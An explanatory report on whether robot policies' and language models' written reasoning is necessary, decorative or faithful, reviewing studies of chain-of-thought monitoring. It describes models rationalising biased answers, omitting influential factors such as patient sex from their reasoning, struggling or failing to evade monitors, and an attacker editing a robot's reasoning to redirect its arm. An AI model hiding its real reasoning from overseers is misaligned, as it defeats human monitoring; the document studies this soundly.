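# Necessary and decorative reasoning in robot policies, and what it means for faithfulness

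## What it means for a robot's written reasoning to be necessary or decorative

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a model that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Some VLAs write text before they output an action, describing what is on the table, which steps remain and which way the arm should go. Researchers call this text an embodied chain of thought, or a reasoning chain.

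A robot's written reasoning appeals to anyone supervising the robot because people can read it. But text that comes before an action may not have caused it. Some policies may need the text to get the action right. Others may follow the text even though they could get the action right without it, and in others the text may have no effect on the action.

### The action chunk and the reasoning chain

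Most VLAs learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the demonstrated action likely, given the camera images and the instruction. On the WidowX, a small research arm used in many of these experiments, an action is seven numbers, six for the change in the gripper's position and rotation and one for opening or closing it. Many policies output a short run of actions at once, called an action chunk. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a reasoning chain, outputs a chunk of 10 actions, and repeats the cycle every 10 simulation steps.

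The format of the chain comes largely from *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Partway through a task, the paper's policy produced the following chain, slightly condensed here.

| Part of the chain | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup |
| Plan | Four steps: reach the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, put the mushroom in |
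| Subtask, with a reason | Move to the cup, since the arm already holds the mushroom |
| Movement phrase, with a reason | Move down, since the cup is below the arm |
| Gripper position | [111, 61] |
| Object boxes | White cup [124, 25, 176, 113]; a wooden table, listed twice with almost the same box |

The numbers are pixel coordinates in the camera image. The movement phrase seems to have been wrong, since a person gave feedback on this chain that the cup was in front of the gripper. It is hard to see what the second wooden table could contribute.

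Other policies use looser formats. When DeepThinkVLA has to turn on a stove, it writes a few sentences without pixel coordinates. It writes that the stove and its knob are at the right-middle of the scene and that the arm is nearby, then ends with the command to turn the knob.

Zawalski and colleagues generated the training chains after the demonstrations had been recorded, with no record of what the human operators had been thinking. An object detector supplied the boxes. A script compared the arm's position with its position four steps later and turned the difference into a phrase such as "move left". Then Gemini, Google's language model, received the instruction, a description of the scene and the movements the robot had made, and wrote a plan and reasons to fit them. The reasons in the training data are therefore justifications of actions that had already happened. At run time, the policy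 writes its reasoning before it acts, and experimenters have to test whether it acts because of what it wrote.

### The bypass path

Write *o* for the observation (the camera images and, to keep things short, the instruction too), *z* for the chain and *a* for the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe reasoning policies for driving in this form:

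π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) π(z | o)

The right-hand factor is the probability that the policy writes chain *z* given the observation. The other factor is the probability that it then takes action *a* given the chain and the observation. This factorization follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any policy that writes before it acts, even if *z* has no effect on the action.

In π(a | z, o), the action stage receives the images and the instruction (*o*) directly, alongside the text (*z*). A bypass path is any route that carries the images or the instruction to the action stage without passing through the text.

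At one extreme, π(a | z, o) = π(a | o) whatever the chain contains, so the text has no effect on the action. At the other, π(a | z, o) = π(a | z), so the observation can affect the action only through the text. Foutter and colleagues take a strict version of this second case as their ideal, in which each stage of reasoning depends only on the stage before it and the action depends only on the last stage.

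Working policies do not choose actions from their written reasoning alone. "Move down" leaves out how far, how fast and at what angle, and even the object boxes are flat rectangles with no depth. An arm with only this text to go on would be nearly blind, so developers deliberately let the policy also use the image directly when it chooses an action. How much the action depends on the text and how much on the image still has to be measured.

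### Five terms and one example

In an invented example, a robot arm faces a red mug on the left and a blue mug on the right. The instruction is to put the red mug on the shelf. The policy writes that the counter is wooden, that the red mug is on the left, and that the arm should move left. The arm moves left and takes the red mug.

Written reasoning is *necessary* when the policy cannot reach the right action without it. If a robot arm told to pick up a red mug still does so after we delete its reasoning, the reasoning was not necessary, because finding a red object takes one look. Suppose the same arm must instead stack five mugs so that each is smaller than the one below and no two neighbours share a colour. If it can pick the right mug to start with only after writing out the order, the reasoning is necessary for that task.

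Reasoning is *load-bearing* if changing its content changes the action, whether or not the policy could have managed without it. In the two-mug example, if we edit "left" to "right" throughout the chain and the arm then goes right and takes the blue mug, the text was load-bearing, even though we have just seen that it was not necessary. Deleting the text and editing it can give different results because the action stage can rely on the image when there is no text, but may follow wrong text when it is in the input.

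In one simulated run, Trinh and colleagues left the instruction intact but replaced "stove" with "cream cheese box" in the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy. The robot lifted the box. The written reasoning therefore affected what the robot did, but the run doesn't show whether the policy needed it to do the original task.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make a similar distinction for individual reasoning steps in text-only models. They first change the numbers in one step slightly and leave the earlier steps alone. If the model's confidence in its original answer hardly changes, the step was not needed. They then corrupt the earlier steps, keep the step itself intact, and check whether it still makes the original answer more likely. The two checks often give different results for the same step, so a step can affect the answer without being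 necessary.

*Decorative* reasoning can be removed or altered with little or no effect on the action. In the mug example, changing "the counter is wooden" to "the counter is marble" would presumably not change what the robot does. Zhao and colleagues use the word in much the same way, for steps with minimal causal effect on the answer. One chain can contain both necessary and decorative steps, so a verdict on the whole chain may hide the differences between them.

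Written reasoning may sometimes be decorative in robots too. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) shows reasoning chains with incorrect or hallucinated features from runs in which the robot still completed the task. These successes don't establish that the text had no effect, because a misplaced bounding box might have shifted the arm a little without spoiling the grasp. Only editing the text with everything else held fixed would show whether it affected the robot's actions.

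*Functional* reasoning improves task performance, during training or at run time. Suppose engineers train two copies of the mug robot, one on demonstrations alone and one on demonstrations with chains, and the second does better even with its text switched off. The reasoning was functional, perhaps because predicting mug locations gave the network better internal features, but it was not load-bearing, because at run time there was no text for the action to depend on. Chen and colleagues report such gains from reasoning dropout, a training method that leaves the chain out of some examples so that the policy can act with or without it. Reasoning can also be load-bearing without being functional. If an arm acts on its text and the text is usually wrong, the reasoning makes its performance worse.

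*Faithful* reasoning reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose the red mug's handle faced the gripper in every training recording, and the network learned to choose by the handle. The chain still places the red mug on the left, and the arm still goes left. Editing "left" would redirect the arm, so the text is load-bearing, and it may well have improved training, so it is also functional. But it is not faithful, because a reader would think the network chose by colour. If somebody turned both mugs around, the arm might take the blue one while the text labelled it red. Similarly, for the stack of five mugs, the written order could be necessary and the reasons beside it false.

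Decorative reasoning can also be faithful in a loose sense. The network might find the mug by its colour and the chain might report this correctly, even though the arm would have gone left whatever the chain contained. Foutter and colleagues would not count this as faithful, since they require the stated reasons to determine the manoeuvre. It could pass on a looser reading of "reflects", which is one reason to separate the question of whether the chain affects the action from the question of whether it is accurate.

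Faithfulness also differs from *consistency*, which is agreement between the written reasoning and what the robot does. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as a misalignment between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions, which in this report's terms is a gap in consistency. The robot that chooses by the handle is consistent as long as the red mug's handle faces the gripper, but its explanation is still false.

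### Where dependence on the text comes from

When an experiment shows that the action follows the text, there are at least three possible reasons, and more than one can apply to a policy at a time.

Written reasoning may be necessary because a task needs more computation than a network can do in a single pass. Writing down intermediate results lets the network do more. Chen and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that a transformer (the standard design of a language model) of fixed size cannot solve problems such as integer arithmetic in one pass, but can with a long enough chain of reasoning. They distinguish these problems from the robot tasks they study, which mostly require common-sense knowledge about objects rather than long deductions. The five-mug stack is closer to arithmetic than the two-mug task is.

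Training may have taught the policy to use the text. In Zawalski and colleagues' recipe, the chain always comes before the action, and the movement phrase is computed from the motion the policy must learn to reproduce, so relying on that phrase is an easy way to lower the training error. A policy can also learn to ignore the text, because imitation training does not penalise this when the image alone is enough to predict the demonstrated action.

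*Fast ECoT* (2025), a study of faster reasoning for robots, gives a little evidence for the role of training. It cut the reasoning chain off after a given number of steps, forced the policy to output an action immediately, and treated a large distance between actions as a sign that the policy depended on the missing steps. Dependence was notably low when the policy had written no reasoning steps. The paper says this is probably because the policy started from OpenVLA, an open-source policy that had already learned to act without reasoning.

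The architecture may limit what the action stage receives besides the written reasoning. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot policy that first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements. Its action stage receives the camera images, the state of the robot's body and the subtask, but not the overall instruction. An instruction to put away the dishes can therefore affect the movements only through the subtask. The images still reach the action stage directly, so a cluttered sink could lead to a movement that the subtask doesn't mention. DeepThinkVLA, by contrast, passes the image, the instruction and the reasoning chain to its action stage.

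These reasons differ in how long they are likely to last. Further training can undo a habit that training created, but only a redesign of the model can add a missing connection. And a more capable network may not need written reasoning for a task where a less capable one does.

The benchmark matters here as well, because it determines how often the text has anything to decide. Three names recur in this literature.

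- LIBERO tests simulated tabletop manipulation, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer.
- BridgeData V2 is a dataset of about 60,000 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control, and the evaluations built around it test whether a real WidowX arm can cope with new objects, positions and instructions.
- VLABench tests, in simulation, tasks that call for common-sense knowledge and planning over several steps.

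Trinh and colleagues parsed the task files of LIBERO's four main suites and found that LIBERO-Goal is the only one where language alone determines what to do, since all ten of its tasks share one scene. In LIBERO-Long, the scene mostly determines the task. A policy could do well there with a reasoning chain that carries almost no information, so a high score is not evidence that the chain is informative.

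### What a person reading the chain can use

Zawalski and colleagues give an example of how written reasoning could help people oversee a robot. Their robot was told to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. Its reasoning chain seemed to show why, since the policy had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. A person could spot the mistake and correct the text. They warn that this kind of inspection is not fully reliable, because a policy could write one plan and then deviate from it, though they add that in practice the chains often correlate strongly with the actions. That correlation is again evidence of consistency, but it does not establish whether correcting the label would have led the robot to pick up the screwdriver.

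If the label is decorative, correcting it does nothing, so the person at the controls has a plausible explanation for the failure but can't fix it by editing the label. If the label is necessary, the person can correct it before the arm moves, but so can anyone else who can edit the text. Trinh and colleagues argue that the same property allows both repair and corruption, and that an attacker who controlled the software serving the policy would not have to touch the camera or the workspace.

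The plan on the monitor's screen can also be older than the movement it is supposed to explain. A full chain takes about 350 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one by one), compared with 7 for an action alone, so Zawalski and colleagues update the higher-level parts of the chain only every five steps in their main experiments.

How much this matters depends on what the monitor is used for. Text that usually agrees with the robot's movements may be enough to predict the next one. Correcting the robot through its text works only if its movements depend on that text. Judging what the robot will do in a kitchen where the mugs face the other way requires knowing the actual basis of its choice, which the text may omit even when the movements depend on it.

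## What experiments on text models show about necessity, difficulty and scale

Text models are easier to test than robots. When someone edits a model's reasoning, its answer to a multiple-choice question either changes or stays the same, whereas a robot arm's movement may shift slightly for unimportant reasons. Experiments on text models suggest that how much a model relies on written reasoning depends mostly on how hard the task is for that model. They also suggest that reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer, even when the model needed the reasoning to answer.

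### Four ways to tamper with written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, covering subjects such as school science, algebra and logic. The model wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning before each answer, which the researchers then altered.

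In one test, researchers cut the model's chain of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer from the first sentence of a four-sentence chain as from the whole chain, the last three sentences did not affect the answer.

In another test, the researchers inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people own at least four. The researchers then had another model rewrite a sentence of the reasoning, which changed 24% to 20%, and let the first model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the answer choices, and picked 4.67%. The model used the wrong figure from the altered reasoning even though the question still contained the correct one.

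The other two tests dealt with different explanations of why writing out reasoning helps. To test whether a model only needs the extra computation that comes with producing more text, the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. To test whether the exact wording carries useful information that a human reader would miss, they had a model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same.

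The results varied a lot between tasks. In the table, the truncation and mistake scores are roughly the average share of altered reasoning chains that led to a different answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
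| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the reasoning was close to decorative. On logic questions, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored its reasoning on logic questions.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied most on its written reasoning in tasks where it performed worst without it. They also warn that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning process. A chain of thought could pass all four tests and still misdescribe that process.

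### Whether larger models rely on their reasoning less

If reasoning doesn't affect a model's answers to questions it can answer without reasoning, it should affect larger models' answers less often, because they can answer more questions without it. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a series of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters by counting how often each model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

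On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On six tasks it changed its answer more often than any other model in the series, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from writing out their reasoning. When the models added between 2 and 16 numbers, reasoning likewise made less difference to the answer if the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that a model produces faithful reasoning on a task only if it is capable enough to use the reasoning, but not so capable that it can do the task without it.

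This count is closer to a test of necessity than of faithfulness, because a chain that changes nothing can still be accurate.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models and found another problem. Weak models often favour a particular answer letter. A model that picks (A) nearly every time, regardless of the question, gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and this can be mistaken for ignoring its reasoning.

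To correct for this, they shuffled the answer choices and counted how often the model, without reasoning, still picked the same letter. Then they divided one share by the other:

corrected score = (same answer with and without reasoning) ÷ (same letter after shuffling)

Suppose two models each give the same answer with and without reasoning 90% of the time. The first favors (A) regardless of the question, so it also picks the same letter 90% of the time after the answer choices are shuffled, and its score is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. The second picks the correct answer wherever it appears. With four choices, it picks the same letter after shuffling about 25% of the time, so its score is 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. A higher score means less reliance on reasoning.

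After this correction, the weakest models no longer stood out as unfaithful, but accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% before. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful, and they advise against using the measure to judge faithfulness. The two-model example suggests that the division itself may produce part of the correlation, because it raises the score of any model that can find the right answer under a new letter.

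Even after the correction, larger models in the Llama 2 family (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) still relied on their reasoning less. The reply is therefore a good reason not to call the measure "faithfulness", but a weaker reason to doubt that large models can often do without their written reasoning.

Human judgements of unfaithful reasoning also cast doubt on Bentham and colleagues' corrected score, by which accurate models look less faithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful ones came with wrong answers. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the first compares models and the second compares answers, but the score and the labels are probably not measuring the same thing. Angdembay and colleagues also tried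 to detect the unfaithful chains with automatic measures of model behaviour, which did somewhat better than chance when the answer was correct and no better than chance when it was wrong.

Other studies from 2026 disagree about size, partly because each measures something different.

- In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer before it had finished reasoning. They tested the DeepSeek-R1 family on general-knowledge questions. At the start of the reasoning, the probes were more accurate on larger models, although the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were much alike. This fits Lanham and colleagues' account.
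- *Lie to Me* (2026) compares how often 12 reasoning models acknowledged hints in the question. Size explained only 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%.
- *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares two models that each use 10 billion parameters per token. One had a necessity score of 37% and the other 0%. The best predictor was whether developers had trained the model to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek fitted this pattern, but Grok and Gemini did not.

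A model may fail to mention a hint and still depend on every step it writes, so the hint study is not evidence for or against the claim that larger models rely less on their text. A proper test of that claim requires a task that models cannot do without writing out steps.

### Reasoning as computation and reasoning as rationalisation

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish two roles of written reasoning. The reasoning is computation if the model needs the text to work out its answer, and rationalisation if the model already has the answer and writes the text to justify it. An explanation of why 7 + 5 = 12 is probably rationalisation, while the working for a sum of 16 three-digit numbers is more likely to be computation. Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to hide their reasoning from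 a monitor when they need it to do the task.

Models can rationalise their answers to ordinary questions as well as trick questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents models that had systematic biases and wrote justifications that left the biases out. Models trained to think at length did this less, but still did it.

If a model uses its written reasoning to compute the answer, forcing a wrong step into that reasoning should produce a wrong answer that follows from the step. Xin (2026), an independent researcher, tested this with a puzzle in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* Four boxes hold the letters A to D. The model reads a list of swaps, writes the contents of all four boxes after each swap, and then gives the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

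Suppose four boxes hold A, B, C, D, and the model has to swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2 and then those of boxes 3 and 4. After the first swap it should write B, A, C, D. The experimenter replaces this with C, A, D, B and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the text, it will swap the last two letters of the false arrangement and answer C, A, B, D. If it has kept track of the boxes internally, it can still give the correct answer, B, A, D, C.

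Xin ran the puzzle on 25 open models. The table gives the results for one family, Qwen3, in the versions its developer trained further as assistants.

| Parameters | Answer follows the false step | Correct without writing, 2 swaps | Correct without writing, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 45% | 5% |
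| 14 billion | 100% | 58% | 4% |

Larger models followed the false step more often, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found on most of their tasks. This may be because the text was necessary for puzzles with four or more swaps, which the last column shows none of the capable models could do without writing. With two swaps, larger models were increasingly able to solve the puzzle internally, and Xin expects their reliance on such short chains to fall eventually. On this account, greater size reduces a model's reliance on its written reasoning only once the model can do the task without it.

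Some of the increase reflects ability at the task, since a model that can't do swaps can't carry a false arrangement forward correctly either. Across the 25 models, the share of answers that followed the false step correlated strongly (r = 0.99) with how accurately the models wrote their own steps. Xin therefore separately examined the problems where the model's unedited steps had been correct up to the edit. On these problems, the smallest Qwen3 model still followed the false step only 44% of the time, and reliance still rose with size among the capable models.

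This result appears to conflict with an experiment Xin cites, in which larger models coped better with errors that researchers had inserted into mathematical reasoning. In a maths problem, the correct number is usually still in the question, as the 24% was in the television example, so a strong model can look back and recalculate. The list of swaps is still in the question too, but to recover, a model must silently redo every swap up to the edit. Whether a model follows a false step therefore depends partly on how easily it can get the right information elsewhere.

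Xin's puzzle is artificial, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. The experiment also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning for reasoning, because Xin switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models think at length, and such training may matter most there. With that mode off, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters behaved almost the same before and after their later training, which seems to conflict with *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*.

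### Four levels of necessity

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer without needing it for the particular thing a monitor is looking for. If so, an overseer can't trust the text to reveal what influenced the answer just because the model needs its reasoning for the task.

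They propose four levels. In their main example, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details, and the monitor's task is to determine whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token.

| Level | What the model needs the reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is so easy that the model can give the diagnosis at once. |
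| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but it can take age into account in a single pass at the end. |
| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor cares about | Age subtly biases the written working itself, so the model cannot simply add its influence at the end. |
| 3.m | Processing that factor in at least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it | The model has to work through a long chain of thought about what the patient's age implies. |

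Each level includes the requirements of the levels before it. The *m* in level 3.m is a number, so level 3.50 would require at least 50 consecutive passes spent mainly on age.

Even at level 3.m, the model doesn't have to mention age and could write unrelated words while it works on the question internally. Bürger and colleagues still expect the text to become informative if *m* is large enough and nobody has trained the model to disguise its reasoning. They think Emmons and colleagues' experiments very likely reached this level, which would explain why monitors did so well there. But this is a hypothesis, and Bürger and colleagues tested only levels 0, 1 and 2.

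### Testing for level 1 and scoring the omissions

To test for level 1, Bürger and colleagues prevent the model from reasoning by making it begin its response with "The final answer is:" and read off the probability it assigns to the correct diagnosis. If this is below 0.01, they count the reasoning as necessary for that answer. The threshold is strict because a blind guess among ten diagnoses would give each one a probability of 0.1, so the model must have almost ruled out the correct one. It therefore can't have been justifying an answer it had before it started writing, but it might still settle on the answer halfway through and spend the remaining sentences justifying it.

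They then estimate how often a fact, such as the patient's sex, influenced the answer. They run the model many times with the full description of the patient, and many times after deleting the sentence that contains the fact. Call the probability of a correct diagnosis *p* with the fact and *q* without it. The total effect of the fact is *p* − *q*. The minimum share of correct answers that it influenced is

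R = (p − q) / p

or zero if deleting the fact doesn't lower the probability of a correct answer. Another language model reads the reasoning behind the correct answers and counts the share, *s*, in which the diagnosing model actually used the fact. Repeating it in a summary of the patient doesn't count. The monitorability score is

M = s / R

with a maximum of 1. A score below 1 means that the text mentions the influence less often than the influence must have occurred.

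For example, suppose the model is always right when given a certain laboratory value (*p* = 1) and right half the time without it (*q* = 0.5). Then R = (1 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.5, so the value must have influenced at least half of the correct answers. If the model uses the value in only 10% of its written explanations, M = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

The true influence could be larger than R, because the model may have relied on the laboratory value every time and used other evidence only when the value was missing. The score errs in the model's favor here, so a low score is strong evidence of an omission. A high score is much weaker evidence of openness, because a model that claimed every fact was important would get the maximum score of 1.

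The method also can't label a single response as influenced or not. A language model's output is partly random, so an answer may change between two runs for reasons unrelated to the deleted fact. Bürger and colleagues therefore sampled up to 2,000 chains per condition, using half to select the cases and half to score them. They kept only cases with a total effect above 8 percentage points, partly because they doubt that a tiny effect deserves a mention.

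### Patient sex and a query about thyroxine

The clearest omissions occurred in thyroid diagnosis, where Qwen3-8B chose between ten diagnoses based on 22 facts about each patient. These facts included the patient's sex and whether the record contained a query about thyroxine use. Thyroxine is a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe as a drug.

In the cases where the reasoning was necessary, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine query at least 24%. The model almost never used either fact in its written reasoning, so both monitorability scores were close to zero. These percentages are averages over the cases that passed the filters, so they don't measure how often sex matters across all thyroid patients.

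Sex and age also had low scores in a second medical dataset with 48 possible diseases. But the model didn't leave out everything. In a third dataset, where it had to guess an athlete's sport, the only shortfall at level 1 was for the host city of the games, and that shortfall was not statistically significant. The researchers checked labels by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of those from the language model that read the reasoning, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain scores near zero.

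These omissions may have different causes. Normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, and the model may simply have applied the right range without mentioning it, as a doctor might. It may also have had a slight bias towards certain diagnoses, or reasoned about the patient's sex internally and written about something else. Bürger and colleagues can't tell which of these happened, and an overseer would worry about some of them much more than others.

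The omissions so far could still have been at level 1, if the model did its necessary work in writing and added the influence of sex only at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this for patients with one of the ten diagnoses. They deleted the patient's sex from the description and let the model reason without it. They stopped the reasoning at 20 points, forced an answer at each, and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. At that point they put the patient's sex back into the description and let the model compute only its answer. They kept both the written reasoning and the internal activity stored while writing it fixed, so sex could affect only the final step.

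The change in the probability of the correct answer is called the direct effect. If the model can add the influence of sex at the end, the direct effect should be about as large as the total effect. It was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention the patient's sex. This puts these omissions at level 2 or above.

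The evidence for level 2 is weaker than the evidence for level 1. It comes from one diagnosis, with 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. Bürger and colleagues chose the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer, because it can't yet give the right diagnosis near the start of the chain and has often written its answer down near the end. By then, a new fact may have been less able to change the result. When the researchers kept the words fixed but let the internal activity change, the direct effect rose to about 22% for the thyroxine query and stayed at about 8% for sex, both still well below the total effect.

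These experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or for deliberate misbehaviour. But one good example is enough to show that a model can need its reasoning to answer correctly while that reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

### What may carry over to robots

None of these experiments involved a robot, so their implications for robots are hypotheses. The most useful hypothesis is that a policy can need its chain of thought to complete a task without needing it to account for the factor a monitor is meant to check.

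The robot arm described earlier can stack five mugs correctly only after it has written out the order. If a person reaches across the table while it works, a monitor may need to determine whether the arm has taken the person's hand into account. The arm might swerve around the hand, or fail to, because of what the camera shows at that moment. The text could describe the order of the mugs perfectly and never mention the hand, which would be level 1.

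A level 2 case would be harder to notice. Suppose the people who recorded the demonstrations tended to leave chipped mugs until last. The policy might then write a slightly different order whenever a mug has a chip, and explain that order entirely by size and colour. Its movements would follow the written order, which would be necessary for the stack, but a reader would not learn from the explanation that the chip mattered.

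Level 1 omissions may be common in robots, because a visible factor can affect the movement through a bypass path. A policy may also use the image to recover from a false sentence, much as a language model can recover from a wrong number by referring back to the question. But robot policies often learn from chains that name objects and directions, which may make them more likely to mention both.

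To find out whether the hand affects how the arm moves, an evaluator would therefore have to vary the hand as well as the chain of thought. If the arm moves differently when the hand is there, but the hand rarely appears in the written reasoning, the monitor is missing that effect, even if the robot stacks mugs badly without its reasoning.

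## Judging whether a robot task needs multi-step reasoning

Before deleting or editing a robot's written reasoning, an evaluator can ask whether the task needs any. Text models relied on their reasoning most when they could not do the task without it, and the same may hold for robots. The evaluator can partly answer this question with mathematics, because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to output something.

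### How many chained steps fit in one pass

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens at once and passes its results to the next. One pass can therefore do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but the number it can do in sequence depends on the number of layers. The language model inside π0.5, the household robot policy described earlier, has 18 layers. A more cluttered kitchen gives each layer more to process, but the number of layers stays the same.

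The network can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. It runs once for every token it writes and rereads the earlier tokens each time, so each pass can build on the results of previous ones. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

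They also trained transformers on four kinds of problem, with and without written steps. One was modular addition (adding numbers and keeping only the remainder), which a network can do in parallel. The other three were combining a series of reorderings, repeatedly squaring a number, and working out the output of a logic circuit, which theorists believe must be done step by step. A few layers were enough for these three when the transformers wrote out steps, but without the steps they needed many layers or failed.

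The number of tokens a transformer writes also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can do when this number grows at different rates with the length of its input, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of a circuit of fixed depth |
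| About log *n* | At most slightly more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where this helps |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do (a device with a fixed set of states that changes state with each symbol it reads) |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

The claim that writing adds power rests on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. The last two rows also assume a slightly modified transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives a broadly similar picture, in which nearly all known results place transformers that don't write within the limits of the first row.

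These theorems describe what happens as problems grow. A deep enough network can solve any one problem of fixed size, such as the one facing a robot with four blocks in front of it. The theorems also describe what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. In Xin's puzzle with the letters in boxes, for example, the theoretical argument that reorderings need serial steps applies only with five or more boxes. With four, a fixed number of layers could compute a shortcut. Yet the Qwen3 models did little better than guessing on four or more swaps unless they wrote out the steps.

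A task that takes a long calculation doesn't necessarily need text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes networks that gain extra sequential steps by repeating their internal processing, without putting the results into language.

### Three questions about the task

For a robot, the limit on chained steps is only part of the problem, because a policy also has to know how far it has got. An evaluator can ask:

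1. Does the next action depend on a result that takes many chained steps to work out?
2. Does the scene show what the robot has already done, so that the policy can choose one step at a time?
3. Does the policy have to remember anything that is out of sight?

Whether a robot task needs multi-step reasoning depends first on the next action rather than the whole task, because a policy usually carries out only a short run of movements before it takes a new observation. If choosing the next action requires a long calculation, the policy needs extra computation, and generating text is one way to get it. If the current observation doesn't show what has happened so far, the policy needs a memory. Text can serve as that memory, but only if the policy still has it at the next decision.

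Here is how some invented tasks come out.

| Task | Long calculation before the next action? | Does the scene show progress? | Anything hidden to remember? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting corn in a pot | No | Yes | No |
| Reordering blocks, lifting any block into the free slot | No | Yes | No |
| Reordering blocks, sliding only neighbouring ones | Probably, on a large tray | Yes | No |
| Searching closed drawers | No | No | Yes |

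To put corn in a pot, a policy might write out a four-step plan, as the policy with the mushroom did, but it only needs to know the current step, which it can tell from the image. If the gripper is empty and the corn is on the table, the arm should reach for the corn. If the gripper holds the corn, the arm should move to the pot. Even if the corn disappears into a deep pot, the empty table and empty gripper show that the job is done. The whole plan could therefore be decorative without making the robot perform any worse.

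Reordering blocks looks more like a planning problem, but a robot can do it with a short rule that picks one move at a time. Suppose a tray has four slots in a row, which hold B, A, C and nothing, and the robot has to arrange them as A, B, C and nothing. It can lift any block into the free slot. The shortest solution takes three moves: B goes to the fourth slot, A to the first, and B to the second. Under the rule, if the free slot is some block's proper place, the robot moves that block into it. If the free slot should end up empty, the robot moves any misplaced block there. This produces all three moves, including the first, which seems to require foresight because it takes B further from its proper place. The robot can apply the rule to whatever arrangement it sees without working out the rest of the sequence.

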